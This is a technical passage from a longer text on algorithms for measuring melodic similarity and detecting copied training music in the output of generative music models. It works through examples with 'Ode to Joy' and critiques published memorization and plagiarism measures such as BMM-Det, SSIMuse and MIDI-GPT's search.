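The bottom right cell gives the distance between the two melodies, which is 2. A note-by-note comparison would count three differences, because the added A shifts the F and E out of position. The similarity score is 1 minus the distance divided by the length of the longer melody, here 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

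Phrase B, the altered "Ode to Joy" from the earlier sections, scores much higher. Once a program moves it down two semitones, substituting one of its fifteen notes turns it into the original, so the similarity is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. The exact search found only 55% of its five-note patterns in the original and none of its eight-note patterns. If one note in every eight of a long melody is changed, an eight-note search also finds no matches, but the edit similarity is about 0.88.

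The program first has to allow for a difference in key. It can compare intervals, but the wrong note then changes two of the fourteen intervals and the similarity falls to 0.86. It can also try all twelve transpositions and keep the best score. A faster method counts how long each tune spends on each pitch and shifts one tune until the two counts overlap most. *Finding Occurrences of Melodic Segments in Folk Songs Employing Symbolic Similarity Measures* (Janssen, van Kranenburg and Volk, 2017) found that this method chose the right shift for 93% of pairs of related Dutch folk songs.

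Even unrelated melodies have a similarity above zero. For example, when both are in C major, the first fourteen notes of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" and the first fifteen notes of the "Ode to Joy" have an edit distance of 10, which gives a similarity of 0.33.

### Copied passages inside longer tunes

Edit distance compares whole melodies, so it works badly when a long piece copies one short passage. If a 200-note tune contains an exact copy of the 15-note "Ode to Joy" phrase, the other 185 notes count as insertions and the similarity is below 0.08.

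Local alignment solves this by looking for the best-matching stretch. It also fills in a table, but it adds points for matches and subtracts them for changes. Janssen and colleagues give 1 point for a matching note, take off 1 for a substitution and take off 0.5 for an insertion or deletion:

A(i, j) = max[ A(i−1, j−1) ± 1, A(i, j−1) − 0.5, A(i−1, j) − 0.5, 0 ]

The zero keeps the score from going negative, so a match can start anywhere without a penalty for the music before it. Music after the match doesn't lower the score either, because the final score is the highest value anywhere in the table, divided by the number of notes in the phrase. Tracing back from the highest cell to the nearest zero shows where the copied passage begins and ends, so a musician can listen to those bars.

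The longest common subsequence is the longest series of notes that occurs in both melodies in the same order, with gaps of any size allowed. An algorithm finds its length by filling in a table. If two notes match, their cell gets the value diagonally above and to the left plus 1. Otherwise, it gets the larger of the values above and to the left. Gaps don't lower the score, so this measure is good at finding copies with added ornaments.

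These are the scores for four comparisons with the fifteen-note phrase. The last two columns give a share of those fifteen notes, and the second row assumes that the added notes match nothing:

| Compared with the "Ode to Joy" phrase | Five-note interval patterns found | Edit similarity | Local alignment | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase B, with one wrong note | 55% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
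| A copy with an extra note between every two notes | 0% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| A 200-note tune that contains the phrase | 6% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", first fourteen notes | 0% | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Only the last column separates all three copies from the unrelated tune by a wide margin, and that measure becomes unreliable with longer music. If a tune moved at random among the seven notes of a scale, a program would have to read seven notes on average to find each note of the phrase, and about 105 to find all fifteen. Most unrelated tunes of 200 notes would then contain the whole phrase as a subsequence. An auditor who uses this measure has to limit the gaps between matched notes or compare short excerpts.

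All three tables are also slow to fill in. Comparing a tune of 100 notes with the 2.8 million notes of the folk-rnn corpus requires filling in about 280 million cells. An index of short patterns can pick out promising pieces first, but it will miss heavily ornamented copies.

### Weighting the changes

Basic edit distance penalizes a wrong note equally whether it is off by a semitone or an octave, and whether it is a passing eighth note or a long note at the end of a phrase. Researchers have adjusted these penalties in several ways. In *Musical Models for Folk-Song Melody Alignment*, Van Kranenburg, Volk and colleagues (2009) built scoring rules from different musical features, tested them on 360 folk songs, and concluded that alignment successfully measures similarity when it incorporates musical knowledge.

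One way to account for duration is to repeat each pitch in proportion to its length. With one symbol per eighth note, the "Ode to Joy" phrase has 32 symbols. A wrong quarter note changes two of them, for a similarity of 0.94, and a wrong final half note changes four, for a similarity of 0.88.

*Sampling Variations of Lead Sheets* (2017) describes another approach, an algorithm by Mongeau and Sankoff that can also replace one note with several shorter ones, or several notes with one longer one, in a single step. If a copy splits the final half note of the phrase into two quarter notes, the basic method needs a substitution for the changed duration and an insertion for the extra note. Mongeau and Sankoff's algorithm treats the split as one change, which can be given a low weight because the tune sounds nearly the same.

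Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Music Plagiarism Detection*, combine pitch, duration and metrical position. Inserting or deleting a note costs 1, and substituting one costs:

downbeat factor × (difference in pitch + difference in duration)

The downbeat factor is meant to give errors on strong beats more weight. As printed, though, it is zero unless both notes fall on a downbeat, so every other substitution would add nothing to the total. The program itself presumably works differently. No substitution adds more than 2 to the total, however far apart the notes are, because deleting one note and inserting another adds only 2.

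### PhraseVAE's two measures of memorization

*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* applies edit distance to whole songs. PhraseVAE is a network that compresses what one instrument plays in one bar into a short list of numbers, and PhraseLDM generates a complete song as a series of these lists. The developers take the melody track of each generated song and compare it with every melody in the training corpus:

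similarity = 1 − WER(generated melody, training melody)

WER, the word error rate from speech recognition, is the edit distance divided by the length of a reference text. Here the "words" are the tokens for each note's position, duration and pitch. Pitches are absolute in this format, so a copy in another key could score low.

The melody memorization rate is a generated song's highest similarity to any training melody. The memorization ratio uses the distances to the nearest training melody, d₁, and the second-nearest, d₂:

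T2R = d₁ / d₂

A generated song counts as memorized if its T2R is below 1/3, and the memorization ratio is the share of generated songs below this threshold. The threshold comes from research on memorization in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

The developers generated 20 songs with each version of the model. No songs from the versions with 64 numbers per bar and instrument met the condition. A version with 128 numbers had a memorization ratio of 20% after 140,000 training steps and 55% after 170,000 (rounded to 50% in the paper's text). The ratio was 5% for 20 real songs. The paper reports no values for the melody memorization rate.

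The jump to 55% is too large to be explained by chance, but the 0% score is less certain. With only 20 songs, a model that copied one song in ten would still score 0% about 12% of the time. The 5% for real music is a single song, which may be closely related to another in the collection.

The threshold is also strict. If all unrelated melodies are about equally far apart, a generated song has to match more than two thirds of a training melody before d₁ falls below a third of d₂. A song that copied a whole chorus but was otherwise new would usually not be flagged.

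Duplicates in the training corpus cause a more serious problem. Suppose a generated melody is a near-copy of a training tune, with d₁ = 0.05, and the next tune is unrelated, with d₂ = 0.8. The ratio is 0.06 and the song counts as memorized. If the corpus also contains a slightly different version of the same tune at a distance of 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the copy passes. With two identical files, the ratio is 1, as high as it can be for a completely original melody. (For a perfect copy it is 0/0, which has no value.)

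Such duplicates are common in collections of folk music. In *Optimizing Measures of Melodic Similarity*, Müllensiefen and Frieler searched 577 songs from Luxembourg for close matches and found 49 pairs. Of these, 37 were duplicates with nearly the same melody and title, and ten had nearly the same melody under different titles. The other two pairs were chants made up almost entirely of repeated notes.

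The melody memorization rate doesn't have this weakness, because it uses only the nearest melody. But it doesn't distinguish a copy from a melody full of stock phrases, which the ratio was meant to do. Reporting both measures would help. Another solution is to group related tunes first, as Fathi did before splitting his folk tunes, and then measure d₂ as the distance to the nearest tune in a different group.

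### Matching segments with BMM-Det

All these alignment methods assume that the copied notes stay in order. If someone swaps a song's verse and chorus, edit distance misses the copy, and local alignment finds only one of the two sections. Liu and colleagues designed BMM-Det, the Bipartite Melody Matching Detector, to find short copied passages in any order.

BMM-Det encodes each melody as differences in pitch and duration between neighbouring notes. It cuts both melodies into overlapping segments of equal length and calculates the weighted edit distance d between every segment of one and every segment of the other. It then converts each distance into a weight between 0 and 1:

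f(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)) / ln 2

A pair of identical segments gets a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.45 at a distance of 1, 0.18 at 2 and 0.07 at 3, so a few close matches count for more than many vague resemblances. An algorithm then chooses the set of pairs with the largest total weight, using each segment at most once. This total is the "plagiarism degree", and the chosen pairs show which passages match.

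To test the method, Liu and colleagues built MPD-Set, a dataset of 2,000 pieces made from songs on the website Wikifonia. Each piece is paired with its copy or its original. They made a quarter of the copies by cutting a song into three to five segments and shuffling them. (The paper calls this "transposition", which normally means a change of key.) For the rest, they took a fragment of one song, changed its key, changed its durations, or had a neural network rewrite its melody and rhythm, and then inserted it into an unrelated song.

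Liu and colleagues tuned BMM-Det on 80% of the dataset and tested it on the rest. For each song, the program ranked the other songs by similarity, and a result was correct if the true partner came first. The four other methods compare n-grams. This is how often each was correct:

| Method | Shuffled segments | Changed key | Changed durations | Rewritten melody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF correlation, which gives rare patterns more weight | 100% | 92% | 94% | 8% |
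| Tversky-equal | 100% | 98% | 96% | 14% |
| Sum Common | 100% | 82% | 90% | 4% |
| Ukkonen | 100% | 86% | 90% | 6% |
| BMM-Det | 100% | 98% | 100% | 33% |

Every method does well on the first three types, and BMM-Det's advantage is mostly on rewritten melodies. It still misses two thirds of those, though some may have changed so much that they no longer count as copies. Liu and colleagues note that such melodies can be hard to connect to the originals.

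Across the whole test set, BMM-Det was correct 70.5% of the time, only one percentage point more than TF-IDF correlation. It also ranked the true partner higher, at 7.1 on average against 10.5. These results are worse than the separate figures for each type suggest, possibly because the search within each type covered fewer songs.

The second test used 29 real pairs of songs. Courts had found plagiarism in 20 of them, and the other nine came from a project by Ping An Tech. BMM-Det ranked the right song first for 24 pairs, and the Ukkonen measure did so for 22. Because all 29 pairs were cases of plagiarism, the test shows how well BMM-Det finds a known source, but not how often it would wrongly flag a song that shares a stock phrase with another. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the user.

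In a simpler version of the program, comparing whole melodies instead of matching segments cut accuracy on MPD-Set from 63.5% to 36.5%. The special treatment of downbeats made almost no difference. In four comparisons, it changed accuracy on MPD-Set by at most 1.5 points, and lowered it in three.

### Which measures agree with human judgments

A measure can find copies that a programmer made and still not match people's judgments of which melodies sound alike. Müllensiefen and Frieler asked musicology students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how similar variants of pop melodies were to the originals, and compared the ratings with 39 measures. They kept only students whose ratings were consistent from one week to the next, which left 23 of the 82 in the first experiment.

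In the second experiment, which mixed true variants with variants of other melodies, the edit distance between intervals came closest to the average rating. A comparison of three-interval patterns, the Ukkonen measure, came second. Measures based on harmony, contour and rhythm alone did worse. A weighted sum of three measures did best of all:

3.03 × interval patterns + 2.5 × rhythm + 1.44 × harmony

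The formula explained 92% of the variation in the ratings. It leaves out the best single measure, interval edit distance, probably because interval patterns already supply much of the same information. The 92% is probably too high, since the experiment used only two melodies with eleven or twelve variants each, and the researchers chose the formula's components from 39 candidates using the same ratings. In one test on new music, however, 47 of the 49 close pairs the formula found among the Luxembourg songs were versions of the same tune.

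However, it did badly on short phrases. When Müllensiefen and Frieler used it to decide whether two phrases of one to three bars belonged to the same group in an expert's catalogue, it ranked a matching pair above a non-matching pair only 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A new combination, based mainly on the edit distance between pitches, raised this to 85%. Their companion paper, *Cognitive Adequacy in the Measurement of Melodic Similarity* (2004), proposes their best measure only for "this specific melodic repertory". In work by other researchers, *Melodic Contour and Mid-Level Global Features* (2015) compared flamenco songs using a combination of duration-weighted edit distance and a pattern count.

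Later studies support part of the ranking. Janssen and colleagues had three experts label 1,891 phrases in 360 Dutch folk songs, and tested how well six measures could locate nearly identical phrases. They scored each measure's agreement with the majority of the experts from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Local alignment scored highest, at 0.668, but two other measures were within 0.005 of it. One adds up the pitch differences between notes in the same position, and the other finds the largest set of notes that match the other melody after a single shift in time and pitch. A vote among all three scored 0.703, while the individual experts scored between 0.86 and 0.88. The combined measure missed about a third of the notes in matching phrases.

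Interval encoding did best with the pop melodies but made results worse with the Dutch phrases, possibly in part because the phrases were short. They had nine notes on average, so one wrong note changes a ninth of the pitches but a quarter of the intervals.

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *How Close to the Theme?*, found yet another ranking of similarity measures. Twenty listeners rated how similar 60 ten-second clips of generated piano music were to the passages from Super Mario games that the model had been given. The overlap in three-interval patterns had the highest correlation with the average ratings, at 0.62. The correlation was 0.49 for the edit distance between contours and only 0.25 for an alignment of intervals that allows stretching in time.

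This doesn't overturn the older result, because Luo and colleagues didn't test the edit distance between intervals. Their clips were also mostly new continuations, and 28 of the 60 shared no three-interval pattern with the original. When they left out the four clips that repeated eight or more notes of the original melody, pattern overlap fell slightly behind two other melodic measures and a measure of note density.

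The ranking has therefore only partly held. Edit distance and short interval patterns have remained among the better measures of melody for twenty years, and combinations have usually beaten single measures, but the order changes with the length of the music and what the judges are asked. What listeners are asked also matters for audio. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) found that a measure designed to recognize cover songs agreed best with listeners about melody and harmony, while more general measures agreed with them about rhythm, timbre and voice.

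## Finding copies in music with several notes at once

The methods in the last section treat music as a sequence of single notes. Piano pieces, string quartets and most pop arrangements have several notes at once, so applying those methods to them means first putting their notes in a single sequence. The usual rule is to sort them by start time, then by pitch from lowest to highest.

Listing simultaneous notes one after another in a single sequence hides copies. Suppose a model copies the fifteen-note "Ode to Joy" phrase and adds two notes under each note of the melody. The melody notes are now three places apart in the sequence, so an exact search for the melody finds nothing. Edit distance counts the thirty added notes as insertions and gives a similarity of only 0.33.

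To extract the melody first, the program has to know where it is. Fifteen three-note chords contain 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, lines that take one note from each chord. Taking the highest note each time fails when the tune is in the bass. Separate tracks help if the file has them, but Meredith points out that information about voices is often missing or unreliable, and that a pattern can include notes from more than one voice even when the voices are clear. Romming and Selfridge-Field (2007), in *Algorithms for Polyphonic Music Retrieval*, say n-grams don't carry over easily to polyphony for the same reason, since a tune may occur in any voice and move between voices.

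Point sets and piano rolls avoid the problem, because an accompaniment adds notes without moving those of the melody.

### The cardinality score

The simplest comparison of two point sets is to slide one over the other and count the notes that coincide. Yin and colleagues call the result the cardinality score:

cs(q, r) = |(q + t) ∩ r| / max(|q|, |r|)

Here q and r are the two excerpts, |q| is the number of points in q, and t is the shift in time and pitch that makes the most points coincide. The score is the number of coinciding points divided by the number of points in the larger excerpt.

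For the altered "Ode to Joy", the best shift moves phrase B down two semitones without changing its timing. Fourteen of the fifteen notes then coincide, so the score is 14/15, or 0.93.

Yin and colleagues compare bar 119 of a Mozart string quartet with bar 155 of a Haydn string quartet. After a shift of 144 beats in time and two steps in pitch, 15 points coincide. The Haydn bar is the larger set, with 19 points, so the score is 15/19, or 0.79. When they add the preceding bar to each excerpt, the same shift makes 18 points coincide, but the larger set now has 52, so the score falls to 18/52, or 0.35.

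The extra bar adds only three matches, so the two composers share just one bar. Yin and colleagues note that many Classical pieces end the way these excerpts do, but the score gives a bar that occurs in hundreds of pieces the same weight as a bar that occurs in one.

The pitches are positions on the staff, so major and minor versions of a passage can match, and durations are ignored. When the viola and cello play the same note together, the two notes become a single point.

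To find the best shift, a program subtracts every point in one excerpt from every point in the other and counts how often each difference occurs. Phrases A and B have 15 × 15 = 225 differences, and the difference "same time, two semitones higher" occurs 14 times. This is the most common difference, so it is the best shift, and its count is the number of notes that coincide after the shift.

*Geometric Algorithms for Transposition Invariant Content-Based Music Retrieval* (Ukkonen, Lemström and Mäkinen, 2003) shows how to do this for a whole collection without storing all the differences. For a query of m notes and a collection of n notes, the running time grows as m × n × log m, and the extra memory grows only as m. In a test collection of about 2.2 million notes, queries of up to 16 notes took less than ten seconds on a desktop computer of the time. A 52-note query like the Mozart excerpt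 would produce about 112 million differences. That is practical for one query, but the time grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, and an audit may involve thousands of queries.

The search can be faster if the auditor only wants close copies. Suppose a copy of a 52-note passage may have at most five misplaced notes. The program divides the passage into six groups of notes. Five errors can't affect all six groups, so at least one group must match exactly. The program looks for these exact matches first, which is much faster, and then checks the other notes only at those places. It still finds every copy with five or fewer misplaced notes.

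### What a rigid shift misses

The score handles tempo changes badly because a single shift has to fit all the notes. If a copy plays the "Ode to Joy" phrase at half speed, no shift makes more than three of the fifteen notes coincide, and the score is 0.20. To find such a copy, the program must also stretch the time axis. *A General Theoretical Framework for Transformed Geometric Pattern Matching in Music* (2026) extends the largest match from shifts to other transformations. For any transformation, the match is the set of notes in the second piece that the transformation maps notes in the first onto. Some transformations map several notes to the same point, so the number of notes involved can differ between the two pieces.

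Small timing differences are just as harmful. In a recorded performance, few notes are exactly a beat apart, and two performances of the same passage may have almost no points in common. Yin and colleagues advise against using the cardinality score on such music.

For this case, Ukkonen and colleagues instead represent each note as a horizontal line from its start to its end, and look for the shift with the greatest total overlap in time. A note that starts slightly late still overlaps for most of its length, and a long note that the copy splits into two short ones keeps its full overlap. In their tests, this search was clearly slower than counting coinciding points.

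Another problem is that adding notes to a copy enlarges the denominator and lowers the score. In the example with two new notes under each melody note, all fifteen melody notes coincide with the original, but the copy has 45 notes, so the score is 15/45, or 0.33. A stolen tune with a thick accompaniment therefore gets a low score. Reporting the number of coinciding notes alongside the score would distinguish this case from a vague resemblance.

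A point set also does worse than a sequence when two melodies have the same pitches in different rhythms. Yin and colleagues point out that such melodies are identical when compared by successive pitch intervals. As point sets, the melodies may not line up.

### Fingerprints from three notes

The second method compares small groups of notes instead of whole excerpts. Arzt, Böck and Widmer developed it in *Fast Identification of Piece and Score Position via Symbolic Fingerprinting* to identify a piano piece from a few seconds of a performance. Yin and colleagues adapted it to look for copying.

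The program takes three notes with start times t₀, t₁, t₂ and pitches p₀, p₁, p₂, and calculates:

pd₀ = p₁ − p₀ and pd₁ = p₂ − p₁

td₀ = t₁ − t₀ and td₁ = t₂ − t₁

tdr = the larger of td₀ and td₁ divided by the smaller

The fingerprint is a code made of the two pitch differences and the ratio tdr, rounded to one decimal place. The ratio gets a plus sign if the first gap is at least as long as the second, and a minus sign otherwise. Transposing the music doesn't change the pitch differences, and changing the tempo doesn't change the ratio.

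The three notes needn't be adjacent. In the "Ode to Joy", the first F, the G after it and the next F start on the third, fourth and sixth beats. These notes skip the second G, and their code is +2, −2, −2.0. Because codes can skip notes, an accompaniment leaves a melody's codes in place, although it adds many others.

To keep the number of codes manageable, Yin and colleagues use only triples in which each pitch difference is between one and six semitones, up or down, and each gap is between 0.5 and 2 seconds. The ratio can then take 31 values from 1.0 to 4.0, each with two signs, and each pitch difference can take 12 values:

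(31 × 2) × 12 × 12 = 8,928 possible codes

All 8,928 codes occurred in the larger corpus of 962 recorded piano performances, so a single code is very weak evidence of where a passage came from. The most common codes rise and fall by fourths, major seconds and minor thirds, with two nearly equal gaps.

### Looking up the codes

The program stores the codes of the training corpus in a table, with the piece and time at which each one occurs. It then looks up each code from the generated excerpt in this table. Each match gives a pair of times, a in the training piece and b in the excerpt, and the program calculates a − b.

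If the excerpt copies a passage that starts 40 seconds into a training piece, matches at 1, 3 and 6 seconds in the excerpt correspond to 41, 43 and 46 seconds in the piece, a difference of 40 seconds each time. Chance matches give scattered differences. The program makes a histogram of the differences for each piece, and the fullest bin shows where the copied passage begins in the piece. The similarity is the number of distinct codes matched in that bin divided by the number of distinct codes in the excerpt.

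Phrase B has 24 different codes if the time limits are in beats. Seventeen of them occur in phrase A at the same offset, and the other seven include the wrong note, so the similarity is 17/24, or 0.71. This is lower than the cardinality score because one wrong note affects every triple that contains it.

The histogram gives a half-speed copy of phrase A a similarity of only 1/5. Five codes remain within the time limits, and all five occur in the original, but the copy falls further behind with every beat, so each code gives a different time difference. Arzt, Böck and Widmer had already dealt with this problem by estimating the tempo from each matching triple and rescaling the time in the query before subtracting. With that correction, all five codes fall in the same bin and the similarity is 1.

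Yin and colleagues tested tempo changes of 10% and 25% and found that the size of the change had little effect on similarity. Bin width, which they varied from 0.1 to 5 seconds, mattered more. Wider bins gave higher scores because they let in more matches from the wrong time. A 25% change moves the end of an eight-second excerpt by two seconds, so without a tempo correction an auditor has to choose between missing true matches and accepting false ones.

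### Timing jitter

Researchers use fingerprints mainly because they should tolerate the uneven timing of real performances. To check this, Yin and colleagues took excerpts from the training performances, moved the start of each note by a random amount, and looked for the piece each excerpt came from. The maximum shift ranged from about 1 millisecond, which is barely noticeable, to about 100 milliseconds, which makes the music hard to recognize.

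Without jitter, the similarity to the source was 1, and it generally fell as the jitter increased. When the maximum shift was 50 milliseconds or more, the source was often not even among the 100 best matches. In those cases, the highest similarity to any other piece was recorded instead, so the scores for the two largest amounts of jitter are slightly too high.

The rounding explains part of this. If three notes are half a second apart and the middle one comes 50 milliseconds late, the gaps become 0.55 and 0.45 seconds, and the ratio changes from 1.0 to 1.2, which is a different code. The method therefore tolerates much less uneven timing than the general idea suggests, and it could easily miss a copy if the model reproduces the piece with its own expressive timing.

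Arzt, Widmer and Sonnleitner, in *Tempo- and Transposition-invariant Identification of Piece and Score Position*, accept ratios that differ by up to 15%. They also measured what it costs to ignore the key. The original fingerprints used three absolute pitches, and replacing these with two pitch differences made the codes far less distinctive. They compared the versions on 326 pieces with 942,238 notes, using short excerpts from piano recordings that a program had transcribed:

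| Fingerprint | Right piece ranked first, 10 notes | Right piece ranked first, 20 notes | Average search time, 20 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three absolute pitches | 60% | 88% | 0.11 seconds |
| Two pitch differences | 30% | 41% | 0.62 seconds |
| Two pitch differences, with verification | 43% | 71% | 0.72 seconds |

To save time, the program verifies only the best 5% of results, using the notes around each match. A matching triple implies a particular transposition and tempo, from which the program predicts where the surrounding notes of the query should appear in the stored piece. It checks ten of them and keeps the match if at least 80% are there, with the right pitch and within 100 milliseconds.

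Longer excerpts didn't help at first, because the tempo changes within them. Even with verification, the program recognized 79% of 100-note excerpts. When it cut them into overlapping groups of 15 notes and followed the matches from one group to the next, it recognized 98%. These queries contain transcription errors that a model's MIDI output wouldn't have, but they follow the stored pieces from start to finish, which makes them easier to find than a partly rewritten copy.

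Fingerprints take the least computation of the three methods on a large corpus. Yin and colleagues found that the time to build the table grows in proportion to the number of notes. The Arzt systems create up to 25 codes per note, or about 24 million codes for the larger collection, and a search takes a fraction of a second because it goes straight to the relevant entries. Other designs need more space. Romming and Selfridge-Field use a pair of notes to fix the key and tempo, then store the positions of the other notes around it. If a window contains up to w notes, storage grows as w² times the size of the corpus, or w times if the program ignores changes of tempo. With 100 notes in a window, allowing for changes of tempo could make the table 100 times larger.

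The limits on each triple also exclude some music entirely. A passage of repeated notes has no valid triples, and neither does a melody whose notes all start more than two seconds apart. As with the cardinality score, accompaniment can also mask a copied tune. If each melody note has two others below it and all combinations fall within the limits, only one triple in 27 consists of melody notes alone.

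### MIDI-GPT and the search for matching bars

The third method compares piano rolls cell by cell. In *MIDI-GPT*, Pasquier, Ens and colleagues (2025) used it to test a model that fills in missing bars in music for several instruments. They took 100 passages of eight bars and four tracks from music outside the training set, removed some consecutive bars from one track, and had the model write replacements. They then searched the training set for bars nearly identical to the new ones.

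Their measure is the Hamming distance, the share of cells that differ between two piano rolls:

H(x, y) = (number of cells that differ) / (number of cells)

The training set contains hundreds of thousands of files, so the search takes two shortcuts. It looks for each bar separately and then combines the results, and it compares small versions of the piano rolls first. A full bar has 48 time steps and 128 pitches. The small version keeps the 88 pitches of a piano and merges every six time steps into one, which leaves 8 × 88 = 704 cells. The program discards any bar at a distance above 0.25 and compares the rest at full size.

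Even so, searching for one four-bar excerpt took an average of 83 seconds on a machine with 32 processor cores, and up to an hour in the worst case. A 64-bar song with four tracks contains 64 such excerpts, so checking it would take about an hour and a half. The method is therefore practical for checking a sample of a model's output, but not everything the model's users generate.

The filter may be less effective than it sounds. If two bars each contain a single line of eighth notes and have no notes in common, their small piano rolls differ in 16 of 704 cells, a distance of 0.02. That is far below the cut-off, so the program would still have to compare the bars in full.

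Empty cells cause the same difficulty in the final comparison. On the full grid, two single-line melodies that never share a pitch have a distance of at most 0.016, while changing one quarter note of the "Ode to Joy" phrase gives a distance of 0.001. The range from a near-copy to a different tune takes up less than 2% of the scale, so a threshold that works for dense piano music could treat any two simple melodies as identical.

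Pasquier and colleagues found that near-duplicates became much less common as the model wrote more bars. They expected this because a single bar is tightly constrained by the music around it and most possible one-bar, one-track excerpts already exist in the data. They concluded that the model reliably produces original variations when it writes four or more bars.

Part of this decline follows from the definition, because an excerpt counts as a match only if all its bars match. If each bar had a 50% chance of matching independently, 50% of one-bar excerpts would match, but only 6% of four-bar excerpts and 0.4% of eight-bar ones. Human music would show a decline too, but the test has no human baseline. The definition also excludes an eight-bar excerpt that copies seven bars and rewrites one.

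A more serious gap is that Pasquier and colleagues' search compares absolute pitches, so it would miss a copy in a different key from the original file, even though they transposed the music at random during training. The search would also miss a copy that starts halfway through a bar.

A second test measured how often the model restored the bars that had been removed. This also happened less often with longer gaps. Restoring a missing bar isn't evidence of memorization if the piece was outside the training set, because the surrounding music may make the answer obvious. But the training data, GigaMIDI, includes a collection with many near-duplicate files, so another version of the piece may have been in the training set.

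### SSIMuse

For the second test, Pasquier and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which ignores the empty cells:

J(x, y) = |x ∩ y| / |x ∪ y|

This is the number of notes the two piano rolls share divided by the number that appear in either. They would have preferred to use it for the main search too, but it didn't work with their shortcuts.

*Assessing Data Replication in Symbolic Music via Adapted Structural Similarity Index Measure* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSIMuse, a measure adapted from a method for comparing images. Its core is the Jaccard index. SSIMuse marks only the start of each note, so long notes count no more than short ones. It also compares how densely the notes are packed.

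The program moves one piano roll over the other and keeps the best score. In the revised version of the paper, it searches over shifts in time and pitch and over different time scales, so it can find a copy in another key or at another speed. A fast Fourier transform, a standard method in signal processing, calculates the overlap for all shifts together, because trying each one separately would be slow.

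These are the scores for the "Ode to Joy" examples, using the plain Jaccard index for the last column:

| Compared with the original phrase | Cardinality score | Three-note fingerprints | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase B, with one wrong note | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| A copy at half speed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| A copy at half speed, after correcting the tempo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A copy with two new notes under each note | 0.33 | Depends on the new notes | 0.33 |

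For phrase B, the Jaccard index (14/16) is lower than the cardinality score (14/15) because its denominator includes both the wrong note and the note it replaced. Neither measure works well when the accompaniment is new.

Ji and colleagues tested SSIMuse on copies of known length. They cut piano arrangements of pop songs into 16-bar excerpts and inserted one, two, four or eight bars from one excerpt into another. They made 4,000 pairs for each length and compared them with 4,000 pairs of unrelated excerpts. The scores rose with the amount of copied music, and even one copied bar raised them.

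That result depended on the settings. The first version of the measure compared piano rolls in one-bar windows and gave more weight to windows that matched well. With two-bar windows, it could no longer detect a single copied bar.

The differences between the groups were statistically significant, but with thousands of pairs in each group, even a small difference in the averages would be significant. An auditor needs to know how often an unrelated pair scores as high as a pair with a copied bar, which can't be determined from the averages. The copies were also exact, so the experiment shows that SSIMuse responds to the length of a copy, but it doesn't show how well SSIMuse detects altered copies.

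In the same kind of test, the music was converted to audio and compared using CLAP and MERT, two neural networks that summarize audio as lists of numbers. CLAP's similarity scores rose with the amount of copying but were close together. MERT's scores didn't distinguish between the amounts.

The revised paper adds a harder test on real cases of similar songs and compares SSIMuse with BMM-Det, CLAP and MERT. SSIMuse retrieved the right song in 23 of 29 cases in one set and 9 of 18 in another. BMM-Det, the melody-matching method from the previous section, found 24 of 29 real pairs in its developers' own test, so SSIMuse, which is designed for polyphony, did about as well in the first set as a method designed for melodies did on the same number of cases. With only 18 cases in the second set, the true success rate there could be anywhere from about 26% to 74%, but SSIMuse clearly misses many real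 cases that people considered similar enough to dispute.

A second version, SSIMuse-V, compares how loudly the notes are played. It could help detect a model that copies a pianist's performance as well as the composition. Average loudness was of little use because it was similar in most excerpts, but the pattern of louder and softer notes matched more closely as the copied passage grew longer.

SSIMuse compares two excerpts in less than half a second, which is fast for a handful of suspected copies but slow for a corpus. The Lakh MIDI Dataset, which many developers use for training, has 178,561 files. At half a second per comparison, checking one generated excerpt against a single excerpt from every file would take about 25 hours on one processor, and most files contain many excerpts.

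### Narrowing down a large corpus

A fast method can select likely candidates for a slower one to examine, but it may discard the copy. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) faced this risk when they looked for duplicate files in *On the de-duplication of the Lakh MIDI dataset*. One of their methods first compared how often each file uses each pitch and kept the 250 closest files. It then aligned the harmonies of those files over time.

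Choi and colleagues tested it on a part of the dataset where file names identify 10,355 duplicates, and it missed 8,730 of them. A simple check for identical notes missed fewer, 6,759. The best single method, a neural network they had trained to recognize files after changes such as transposition, missing tracks and shifted notes, still missed 4,623. Some of these files are different arrangements of the same song, which a search for close copies doesn't need to find. Some of the misses are also due to the strict thresholds Choi and colleagues set to avoid false matches, rather than to the first stage.

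Given the number of misses, a search of a large corpus may still find no copies when some exist. A search that discards most of the corpus after a rough comparison needs its own test. An auditor can insert passages from the training corpus into new pieces, as Ji and colleagues did, change the key, tempo and accompaniment, and count how many of the originals remain candidates after the first stage.

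## How much overlap is normal

A similarity score can't show copying by itself, because human composers' works also overlap. Yin and colleagues mention an earlier test of David Cope's composing program. In twenty bars of its output, 63% of the combinations of pitch and rhythm coincided with those in a piece by Chopin. That figure would be unremarkable if Chopin's own pieces typically shared 60% with one another, but alarming if they shared 20%.

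An auditor needs a baseline to interpret the 63%. They can calculate how many matches would arise by chance, or measure how much human pieces in the same style share with each other. The human baseline is the better guide, but the chance calculation shows why short matches are such weak evidence.

### Matches that arise by chance

Take a corpus of a million notes, and suppose that two intervals picked from it at random agree with probability 0.15. (If all intervals up to an octave in either direction were equally common, the probability would be only 0.04, but melodies favour repeated notes and small steps.) A pattern of n notes has n − 1 intervals. If each interval is independent of the others, the expected number of matches for a random pattern is:

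E(n) = 1,000,000 × 0.15ⁿ⁻¹

| Pattern length in notes | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance matches | 506 | 76 | 11 | 1.7 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.0009 |

Each extra note cuts the expected number of chance matches by a factor of almost seven. A five-note match is therefore almost no evidence of where a passage came from, but only about one random twelve-note pattern in 1,200 would have a match.

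But an audit checks many patterns. A tune of 200 notes contains 189 twelve-note patterns, so the expected number of chance matches is 0.16 per tune, or about 160 in an audit of 1,000 tunes. A corpus a hundred times larger would also produce a hundred times as many chance matches, and the auditor would need patterns two or three notes longer to bring the number back down.

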